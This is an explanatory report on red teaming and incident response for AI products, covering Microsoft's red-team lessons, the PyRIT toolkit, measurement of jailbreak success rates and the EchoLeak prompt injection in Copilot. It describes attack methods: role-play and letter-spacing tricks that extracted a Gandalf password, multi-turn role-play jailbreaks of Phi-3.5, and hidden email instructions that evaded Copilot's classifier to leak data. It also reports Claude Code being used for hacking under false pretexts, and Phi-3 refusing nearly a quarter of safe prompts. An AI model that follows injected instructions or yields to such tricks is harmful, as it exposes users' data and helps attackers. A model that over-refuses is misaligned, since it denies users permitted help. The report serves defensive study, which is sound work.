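# Red teaming and incident response for deployed AI products

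## What AI teams took over from computer security

Companies use red teaming and incident response to look after software that people already use. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find faults before others do. Incident response is the organised work of detecting that something has gone wrong, limiting the damage, fixing the cause and learning from it. Companies that sell products based on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do both. They use "AI incident" to mean an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, is abused, or fails in a way that needs an organised response.

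AI companies took red teaming and incident response from computer security, where the opponent is a human intruder, and from reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Both fields developed around programs that mostly do the same thing each time they get the same input. Language models often respond differently to the same input, which accounts for much of what AI teams have had to change.

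### Red teams

The term "red team" comes from Cold War war games, in which American military planners had one group, the red team, play the Soviet side to test plans against an opponent trying to defeat them. Computer security specialists had adopted the idea by the 1970s, when a US Air Force team broke into Multics, a computer system the service was considering for classified work, and reported how they had done it.

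A security red team agrees with the owner on which systems it may attack, by what means and for how long. Its members then act like intruders, looking for unpatched machines, guessing passwords and sending employees false emails. They write up the route that worked so that the owner can close it. An ordinary tester checks whether software meets its specification, whereas a red team looks for problems the specification doesn't cover. Outsiders who find a flaw uninvited usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay.

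AI companies took the term "red team" from computer security and widened the job. An AI red team, such as Microsoft's, which has tested 100 products, still tries to steal data, but it also tries to make a model produce dangerous or hateful text, and some of its "attacks" are questions that an innocent user might ask. The field hasn't settled how thorough such a team should be. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second among the most cost-effective things the field could still do. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, which calls for some caution. They disclose this interest, and the paper was independently peer reviewed with the disclosure attached.

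### The incident-response cycle

The best-known description of incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012, divides the work into four phases:

1. Preparation. The organisation trains a team, gives it tools, and installs safeguards to keep the number of incidents down.
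2. Detection and analysis. Someone or something notices a problem, and the team works out whether it is an incident and how far it reaches.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The team stops the harm from spreading, removes the cause and restores the service.
4. Post-incident activity. The organisation reports on the cause and the cost, and on how to prevent a repeat.

The phases do not run strictly in order. A team removing malware from one machine will often go back to detection to see whether other machines have it. NIST also wanted a single employee in charge of incident response, with named alternates. Larger teams appoint a lead for each incident, who may spend the whole time coordinating the people doing the technical work.

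In April 2025 NIST replaced the guide. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain why. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could go round the cycle and then stand down. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. The revision therefore spreads the work over the six "Functions" of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and the old phases map onto them like this:

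| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Improvement, a category within Identify, now belongs to every phase. A team that learns something during an incident should often share it right away rather than wait for the final report. Nelson and colleagues add company leaders, lawyers, press officers and outside suppliers to the list of people involved. They drop the old guide's detailed instructions because techniques change too fast for a fixed document. Organisations can still use whichever model suits them, and the four phases are still common vocabulary.

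### Severity levels and on-call duty

Few incidents justify waking an engineer at night, so teams assign each incident a severity level, which determines who gets called and how fast they must act. Companies often number the levels so that the lowest number is the most severe. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident database, where every incident has a severity level. Software can assign the level automatically. For example, one monitor in the study opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of the calls to a service fail within 60 minutes.

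The alert goes to the engineer on call, who has agreed to be reachable throughout a shift and can take emergency steps. The most common of these is probably rollback, which means returning the product to an earlier version. NIST warned in a 2012 guide that on-call duty wears people down, and recommended enough staff for everyone to have uninterrupted time off.

### The blameless postmortem

After a service is restored, someone writes an account of what happened, which reliability engineers call a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the company's name for its way of running large services), says this document should cover the incident, its impact, what people did about it, the root causes and the follow-up work. Google's teams decide in advance which events require one. Typical triggers are a visible outage above some threshold, any data loss,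 a rollback by the on-call engineer, a slow resolution, or a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the fault before any alarm went off. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether it explains the cause in enough depth.

A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The writer then asks why that information was wrong or incomplete. Postmortems avoid blame because people who expect punishment stop reporting faults. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how one of his releases had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had rolled it back at once, and colleagues rewarded him with two bonuses.

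Google is confident that its culture of blameless postmortems has reduced its outages, though it offers no figures. Companies also developed the practice for internal documents. Customers and regulators read published postmortems too, and if no one is named, they may not be able to tell who decided what.

### One chatbot fault from start to finish

Suppose that an online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines sold without prescription. The pharmacy rents the model from an AI company and steers it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. One Monday the pharmacy rewrites the system prompt to make the answers shorter. From then on, about one answer in 200 on children's painkillers gives the adult dose. (The pharmacy and its numbers are fictional.)

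The pharmacy's preparation has left gaps. It keeps old versions of its website but may never have thought to do the same for a system prompt. Its severity scale counts customers who cannot use the site, so a handful of wrong answers looks trivial. Microsoft wrote in a 2026 article on incident response for AI that an inaccurate medical answer and an inaccurate trivia answer from the same model differ in severity, and that no formula can determine by how much.

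The next stage is detection, but none of the dashboards shows a problem. The monitors check only whether the server replies, how quickly, and whether it returns an error code, so they count a prompt, fluent answer with the wrong dose as a success. Even a monitor that could recognise a wrong answer would miss this fault if it used a 4% threshold, because the fault rate is 0.5%. The pharmacy learns of the fault on Wednesday, when a mother telephones.

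AI teams often seem to learn of incidents from people rather than monitors. Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7% of incidents in its other cloud services. Alarms for the AI services were also more often false (11.0% against 3.8%). Some of this is due to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. The data end in February 2024, so the gap may have narrowed.

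Analysis is harder still, because the model chooses its words partly at random and the same input can produce different outputs. A support worker types in the mother's question and gets a correct answer. If each answer is wrong with probability 1/200, the chance of seeing *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − 1/200)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 90% for 20 attempts. An engineer who tries the question 20 times will most likely see no wrong answers and may reasonably close the ticket. It takes about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

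Reading the mother's conversation would settle the matter much faster. But conversations with a pharmacy contain health data, so the company deletes them after a day and lets few employees read them. Microsoft also describes how minimal logging and short retention protect customers but shrink the record that an investigator needs.

Containment is easier if someone is willing to act before understanding the cause. The on-call engineer can restore the old system prompt, if a copy exists, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses. Restoring the prompt will not help if the cause is a change that the AI company made to the model that same Monday, and the pharmacy may have no way to tell. In Microsoft's data, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as others. Chen and colleagues link the delay to human reporting, after which many tickets have to move between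 teams.

Eradication is an odder problem because there may be no line of code to patch. The wrong dose comes from an instruction to keep answers short, which is not a bug, combined with the model's training and the way parents phrase their questions. The pharmacy can add a sentence about children's doses to the instructions, but that sentence may change other answers too. Chen and colleagues report that code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents they examined closely, while code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Their figures cover much more than bad answers, though. Half of the incidents were slow or degraded performance, and only 14.5% were "invalid inference", the category closest to the pharmacy's problem.

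Before recovery, the pharmacy has to decide whether the fix works. For an ordinary software patch, passing the previously failing test once is good evidence. For an AI product, the team needs about 600 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 200, and only for the kinds of question it tried. Being equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

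A better postmortem would go beyond naming Monday's prompt change as the root cause and explain why the new prompt reached customers without an evaluation, a repeatable test that scores a model's behaviour. It would also have to address what happened to the parents. If the chatbot answers 4,000 such questions a day, about 40 parents were told the wrong dose over two days, and the pharmacy cannot identify them without the conversations.

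### Attacks, failures and abuse

Nobody attacked the pharmacy, and NIST's definition of an incident fits its case badly. Nelson and colleagues take the definition from a 2014 US statute. It covers threats to information or systems "without lawful authority" and breaches of law or security policy. AI products need a broader definition, and it helps to sort the incidents it covers by who did wrong.

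In an attack, an outsider turns the product against its owner or users. A typical method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Security teams are used to this kind of problem. When the product fails without an attacker, the habits of reliability engineers are more useful. In abuse, the user is the wrongdoer, and the product does what the user asks. The victims may never have heard of the product, and the response is more like police work: closing accounts, warning victims and talking to the authorities.

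Real events can fit more than one of these categories. A user who writes a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own rules, attacks the product in order to abuse it. An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, can do as much damage to a system as an intruder without anyone intending it. It is still worth classifying an event early, because the category determines who is called to respond.

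Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations in mid-September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The operators had told the model that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, but their sustained activity eventually gave them away. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let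 others check their own networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to see the prompts, the code samples and the failures. Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it, which left other defenders with little they could test.

### Two adaptations of the cycle

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (October 2025) is the longer of two recent attempts to adapt the cycle. The Coalition is an industry group with more than 40 partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), an announcement by OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts the group.

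The Coalition's most concrete addition is a list of what companies should log for every exchange: the prompt, the raw output, the model's name and version, any documents the system looked up, any tools it called, and a session identifier. The raw output matters because the same prompt may not produce it again. With such a log, the pharmacy could have found the 40 parents. The Coalition acknowledges the privacy problem but leaves companies to decide what to keep and for how long, which it advises them to do at the design stage.

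The advice on containment varies with the kind of product:

- For a plain chatbot, filter the inputs and outputs and lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are.
- For a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, reset the memory and isolate the sessions.
- For a system that answers from a store of documents, quarantine the suspect source.
- For an agent, disable its tools.

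The Coalition also settles in advance who may switch a model off. In its sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, the lawyers give advice and the press office is told. After the repair, further red-team exercises check whether the original attack still works. A blameless review should follow within one or two weeks. The Coalition refers readers to their lawyers for government reporting deadlines, which differ between countries and industries. It names NIST's 2025 model as its basis but organizes its own workflow by the four phases of the 2012 model, which suggests that the older cycle is still easier to work from.

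Microsoft's guidance is shorter and mostly about timing. Within the first hour, responders should reduce the harm by crude means, such as blocking inputs known to cause it. This is a stopgap, because adversaries find ways around block lists. Over the next 24 hours, responders use automated tools to search for related cases, possibly thousands of them. The lasting repair to the model or its filters comes afterwards and may take longer. After each stage, Microsoft adds a watch period of continued testing under varied conditions. The pharmacy's 600 answers show why a single round of testing would prove little. Microsoft also accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without tracing the problem to one defect.

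People who handle abuse of AI systems have to look at violent or exploitative material, sometimes for weeks. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks, structured handovers and peer support for them, advice that the older guides had little need for. Part of its reasoning is that exhausted responders make worse decisions.

Microsoft advises teams to prioritize stopping the harm and investigate in parallel, while the Coalition advises making forensic copies before containment. The order hardly matters in the pharmacy case, because saving the faulty prompt takes seconds. But if an attacker has corrupted an agent's memory, resetting it stops the harm and also destroys the evidence, so a team would benefit from deciding the order before an incident.

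The evidence for all this is thin. The Coalition offers five case studies. Four summarise papers in which researchers attacked AI systems to show that it was possible, for instance by planting false records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. The fifth is the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One, a cloud storage breach that involved no AI product. None describes a company using the framework during an AI incident. Microsoft says its principles have been tested but names no incident and gives no numbers. The study by Chen and colleagues, also from Microsoft, supports much of the diagnosis, especially the missed alarms and slow repairs, but does not test whether watch periods or richer logs would have helped.

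Researchers have begun to study real cases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations responded to AI incidents recorded in three public databases. These databases cover only incidents that became public, so they presumably include few that a company contained quickly and quietly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, still list incident response for adaptive language-model systems as an open problem. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked a list of remaining work by cost-effectiveness and placed red-team specifications second and frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents third.

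## How Microsoft's red team tested 100 generative AI products

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from its existing security red teams. At first the team looked for ordinary security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems, such as classifiers. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search engine with a chatbot, and then added AI assistants called copilots to many of its other products. The red team's work grew with these products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Of these products, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So in about three-quarters of the products, the model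 was one part of a larger piece of software.

The paper is a team's account of its own work. All 26 authors worked at Microsoft, they chose the case studies themselves, and they had no control group of similar products released without red teaming. They also don't report how many faults they found, how serious the faults were or how many Microsoft fixed. The paper is therefore good evidence of how a large red team works and which attacks succeed, but it can't show how much safer the products became.

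### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and with what result. Microsoft's has five parts:

- The system is the whole model or application under test.
- The actor is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage, such as gaining access, a technique is a method for that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps someone would need to repeat it.
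- The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work.
- The impact is the damage that follows, either to security (stolen data, for example) or to safety (hate speech or encouragement of self-harm).

Where possible, the team labels its tactics and techniques with codes from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods, so that other security staff can read its findings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it without asking than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

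One of the five case studies concerns an application that processes videos with generative AI. It fits the threat model like this:

| Part | The video application |
|---|---|
| System | A generative AI application that accepts video files |
| Actor | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | Scan for services, exploit one that faces the public, then gain higher privileges |
| Procedure | Find the services, build a malicious playlist file, upload it, and read details of internal resources in the reply |
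| Weakness | Server-side request forgery in an outdated copy of FFmpeg |
| Impact | Unauthorised privileges inside the system |

FFmpeg is free software for handling video. A playlist file lists where to fetch the pieces of a film, so a malicious playlist can make FFmpeg request an address inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach. Security teams knew about this attack, called server-side request forgery, long before chatbots. The service updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. This is the only one of the five case studies that reports a fix. The flaw was not in the AI model, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

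When the team plans an operation, it works backwards through the threat model, starting with possible real-world damage and then looking for ways someone might cause it.

### One operation from scoping to retest

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) is the fullest record of a single operation. It covers the whole cycle for Phi-3, a family of small language models released that year, the smallest of which can run on a phone.

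To scope the tests, the red team first chose two kinds of attacker to imitate: a low-skilled adversary, who simply asks for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who disguises the request with a common encoding or a jailbreak copied from the internet. Both would try single messages and conversations of five or eight turns. The team tested only in English because the first Phi-3 models had no curated training data in other languages. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) adds that the tests covered 15 categories of harm, including phishing, hate speech and false information about elections.

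The team then spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models. Software sent more than a thousand prompts and scored the answers, and people checked the scores and corrected mistakes. Testers also ran some attacks by hand, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. For comparison, they ran the same tests on three rival open models.

Microsoft's red team only identifies and reports risks, and product teams have the staff and budget to reduce them. For Phi-3, a separate group wrote new training examples aimed at the reported weaknesses, mixed them with ordinary examples and trained the models again. After each round of training, the group checked both safety and general quality, and chose a candidate to hand back to the red team.

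Microsoft calls this a "break-fix" cycle and repeated it several times. By the end, the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful answers to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's findings had also guided the retraining, so part of the drop may reflect models that had in effect been trained for this test. Safety training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the unsafe prompts and 23% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 82% and 2%, so a model could evidently refuse most unsafe prompts without also refusing nearly a quarter of the safe ones.

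The red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, using fluent speakers. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four. But when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

### How PyRIT automates an attack

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, began as a set of one-off scripts, and Microsoft released it as open source in 2024. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe six components, which work roughly as follows. A dataset supplies a prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A converter changes the prompt's form, for instance by translating it, encoding it or writing it onto an image. A target component sends it to the model under test. A scorer, often another language model, classifies the answer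 as harmful or not. Memory stores the original prompt, the converted prompt and the answer, and an orchestrator runs the whole sequence.

In a simple attack, the orchestrator sends each prompt once. In a more elaborate one, it gives an attacking model a goal, and that model converses with the target, adjusting each message to the previous reply. The developers demonstrated this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. PyRIT, using GPT-4o as the attacker, solved the first four levels. It posed as a desperate ally in a fantasy story and asked the chatbot to spell out the secret word with a Z and a space between the letters.

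The published transcripts also show why people need to check the scorer. The level 3 password was WAVELENGTH. In one conversation the chatbot left out an E, but the scorer still recorded a success because it checked for something presented as a password and did not have the correct one for comparison.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge hate speech and explicit sexual content well enough, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, where the team turns to specialists. People also choose which risks to test and design attacks that run through several parts of a product. Some judgments could not be automated because there was no agreed answer. In one case study, testers posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. The team was still working with experts in psychology,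 sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

Red teaming has since become more automated. Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that customers can run against their own models and agents. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool in which an operator states a goal in ordinary language and an agent assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The tool's developers claim in the paper's subtitle that it cuts the work "from weeks to hours".

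### The eight lessons

Microsoft reduced the paper to three takeaways for business leaders in a blog post. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the original eight lessons more useful, and listed them in *On Generative AI Security* (2025). In paraphrase they are:

1. Find out what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read an encoding needs no test of attacks written in it. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping a novelist.
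2. Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones.
3. Red teaming is a different activity from safety benchmarking.
4. Automation lets a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. Human judgement remains essential.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. To look for gender bias, the team sent an image generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times each, and labelled the pictures by hand.
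7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones. A company has to worry about outdated video software and prompt injection at the same time.
8. The work of securing an AI system is never complete.

### Why simple attacks often suffice

Much academic research on attacking AI uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. An attacker can use them to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply. But this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

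Microsoft's team often did as well with cruder methods, and sometimes better. In one operation, it tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when testers wrote the same kind of request on top of a picture.

Simple steps can also add up to a serious attack. In another operation, testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used instructions in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions, then used a prompt injection to get the product's model to write a script calling those functions. Running the script let them extract private user data.

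The lesson helps teams decide where to begin, but the evidence for it is biased. A team that tries easy attacks first and moves on when one works will mostly collect easy attacks, and can't tell how many more weaknesses a harder one would have exposed. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend the order by arguing that real attackers also start with whatever is easy.

### One success or a rate

A benchmark compares models by scoring them on a fixed set of questions. People write those questions in advance, so a benchmark covers harms they already had in mind. Red teams can look for others. When newer models seemed more persuasive, Microsoft's team tried to build an automated scammer. Testers told a language model that nobody would be harmed, described some persuasion techniques to it, and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. This showed that someone could build a system that tries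 to talk victims into a scam, but the team gives no figure for how many people it would fool.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which needs only one success. As in the pharmacy case, if an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. This favours the attacker, who can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392.

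A benchmark has to estimate *p* itself, which is harder. If a tester sees one success in 100 tries, the 95% confidence interval for *p* still runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

Researchers often mix up the two quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer method had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, while the older one got a single answer. They then tested Llama 2, an older model from Meta, on 160 undisguised prompts. They asked each one 50 times with the randomness turned up, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. Another research group had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two groups used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone can clearly produce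 a high success rate.

A correctly calculated average can still mislead. One model might comply with each harmful prompt 1% of the time, while another always complies with one prompt in 100 and never with the rest. Both comply 1% of the time on average when each prompt is tried once. After 100 tries per prompt, the first will have complied at least once with about 63% of the prompts, and the second still with only 1%.

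The judge's mistakes can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The prompts may be poor too. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

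Microsoft's red team does some measurement as well as red teaming. It repeats prompts to estimate how likely a failure is, and it compared Phi-3 with rival models. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, since a harm that a red team discovers can become a question in the next benchmark. A company should not present a red team's failure to break a product as evidence of a low failure rate unless it also says what the team tried and how many times.

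### Why the work is never complete

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that engineers cannot solve AI safety by technical means alone. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't remove them.

The team's practical aim, taken from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. In January 2025, the cost of jailbreaking most models was still low. Repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles, raise that cost. So does "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue continually, because a repair can create a new weakness. Laws can help by requiring good security practice and punishing attackers. Companies also keep testing after launch, using automated attacks and reports from outsiders.

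Microsoft's team assumes that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has received. Limiting what the model can access therefore makes a product safer.

Microsoft's red team expects layers of defence to largely contain prompt injection, as they have buffer overflows, a type of memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s. That may prove right, but the team has no measurements of how much its operations raised the cost of an attack. It also sets no threshold at which a product is safe enough to release, so somebody at the company still has to decide when to stop testing.

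### The charge of security theatre

A year before Microsoft's paper, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether AI red teaming was partly "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined 104 research papers and six public exercises on systems such as Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a team should publish. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the harms that were easiest to provoke. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none disclosed its full cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

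A possible innocent explanation for the last finding is that the companies fixed the problems before release. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether they had, because the companies described their repairs vaguely or not at all. They accept that companies may do good work in private, and they found that in every case red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to regulators and companies treating red teaming as an answer to every risk.

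They proposed a bank of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. In Microsoft's paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues answer some of them well, explaining what kinds of system the team tested, whom it imitated and how it attacked. They offer their threat model as a step towards common reporting and acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming. But they leave out the cost of the operations, the level of risk that Microsoft would accept and whether a finding ever delayed a product. The six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so they are not a guide to current practice, but the 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues suggests that standards are still lacking.

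### What red teamers report about their work

Interviews describe red teaming as messier than company papers do. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that managers ordered his team to stop after it had broken into a weather-forecasting system and paused its connected sensors.

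Staffing reflected these priorities. One government project had six junior testers facing seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. The sample is small, and some participants were recruited through others, so these accounts can't be taken as a description of Microsoft. They do show pressures that a company would be unlikely to mention in its own paper. Separating testers from product teams gives Microsoft some protection against these pressures, though the product teams still control the repairs.

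The red teamers also trusted automated tools less than the toolmakers do. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Methods differ by background as well. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting known kinds of bad content. Nineteen tested only single messages, which would have missed the role-play weakness in Phi-3.5 because it appeared over several turns. However, most of the interviewees were academics, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part.

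Microsoft's recent work has moved towards agents. In April 2025 it published a list of ways agents fail, and after a year of further operations, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven more. These include goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent to a different aim, and the compromise of outside components an agent depends on. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) extends testing to many agents that interact with one another.

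Better tools may spare testers some of the unpleasant material, but someone has to label examples before a machine can recognise them. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to have mental-health support and to be able to disengage when they need to. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists possible safeguards, including warnings, opt-outs, breaks and a choice of topics. It also notes that researchers have hardly studied the psychological effects of red teaming. They know more about content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers face an additional strain because they often have to play the abuser or the victim. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and a routine for stepping out of the role after each session.

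In Ren and colleagues' study, most of the testers' companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, managers gradually moved women onto testing AI-generated pornography, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit.

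## Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Atlas

In January 2025, outside researchers told Microsoft that they had found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, chats and files. Microsoft's red team published its paper on 100 products, including Copilot, the same month. Later that year, OpenAI used an AI model to look for the same kind of flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, which includes an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. Both the researchers and OpenAI's model found prompt injections that worked.

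### Why prompt injection resists a complete fix

A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise the morning's emails, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the emails, and the model reads all of it in the same way. Labels can mark where the emails begin, but they are also text, and only training inclines the model to treat what follows as material to summarise. The model may therefore obey an instruction in a stranger's email.

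Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss compares an agent to a person who does everything he reads. He thinks a lasting fix would require either ad hoc controls or a new design that keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. Researchers are trying to build models that tell the two apart more reliably.

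For now, companies depend on training and filters, which make injections succeed less often. These defenses may not be enough against an attacker who can send a lot of email and keep rewording the message until a filter misses it.

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the assistant can reach. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these should prevent data theft even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. But an office assistant needs private files and incoming emails to be useful, so its ability to send data out is probably the easiest to restrict.

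### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found a chain of weaknesses they named EchoLeak.

The attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email while gathering material from the employee's mailbox and files. It then follows the instructions, collects sensitive information from whatever it can access, and leaks it through a request to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click anything, so security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack. According to Gruss, Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from, so the employee could not trace what had happened.

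Microsoft had put defences at several points along this path. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and bypassed a safeguard that removes links. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to block such attacks failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many points of entry.

Aim called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison regards it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the version he outlines, the data leaks when someone clicks a link, so Aim's main advance seems to have been removing the need for a click.

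The repair took most of the first half of 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim reports the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center |
| April | Microsoft attempts a fix and reserves a catalogue number for the flaw |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw and finalises the patch |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish |

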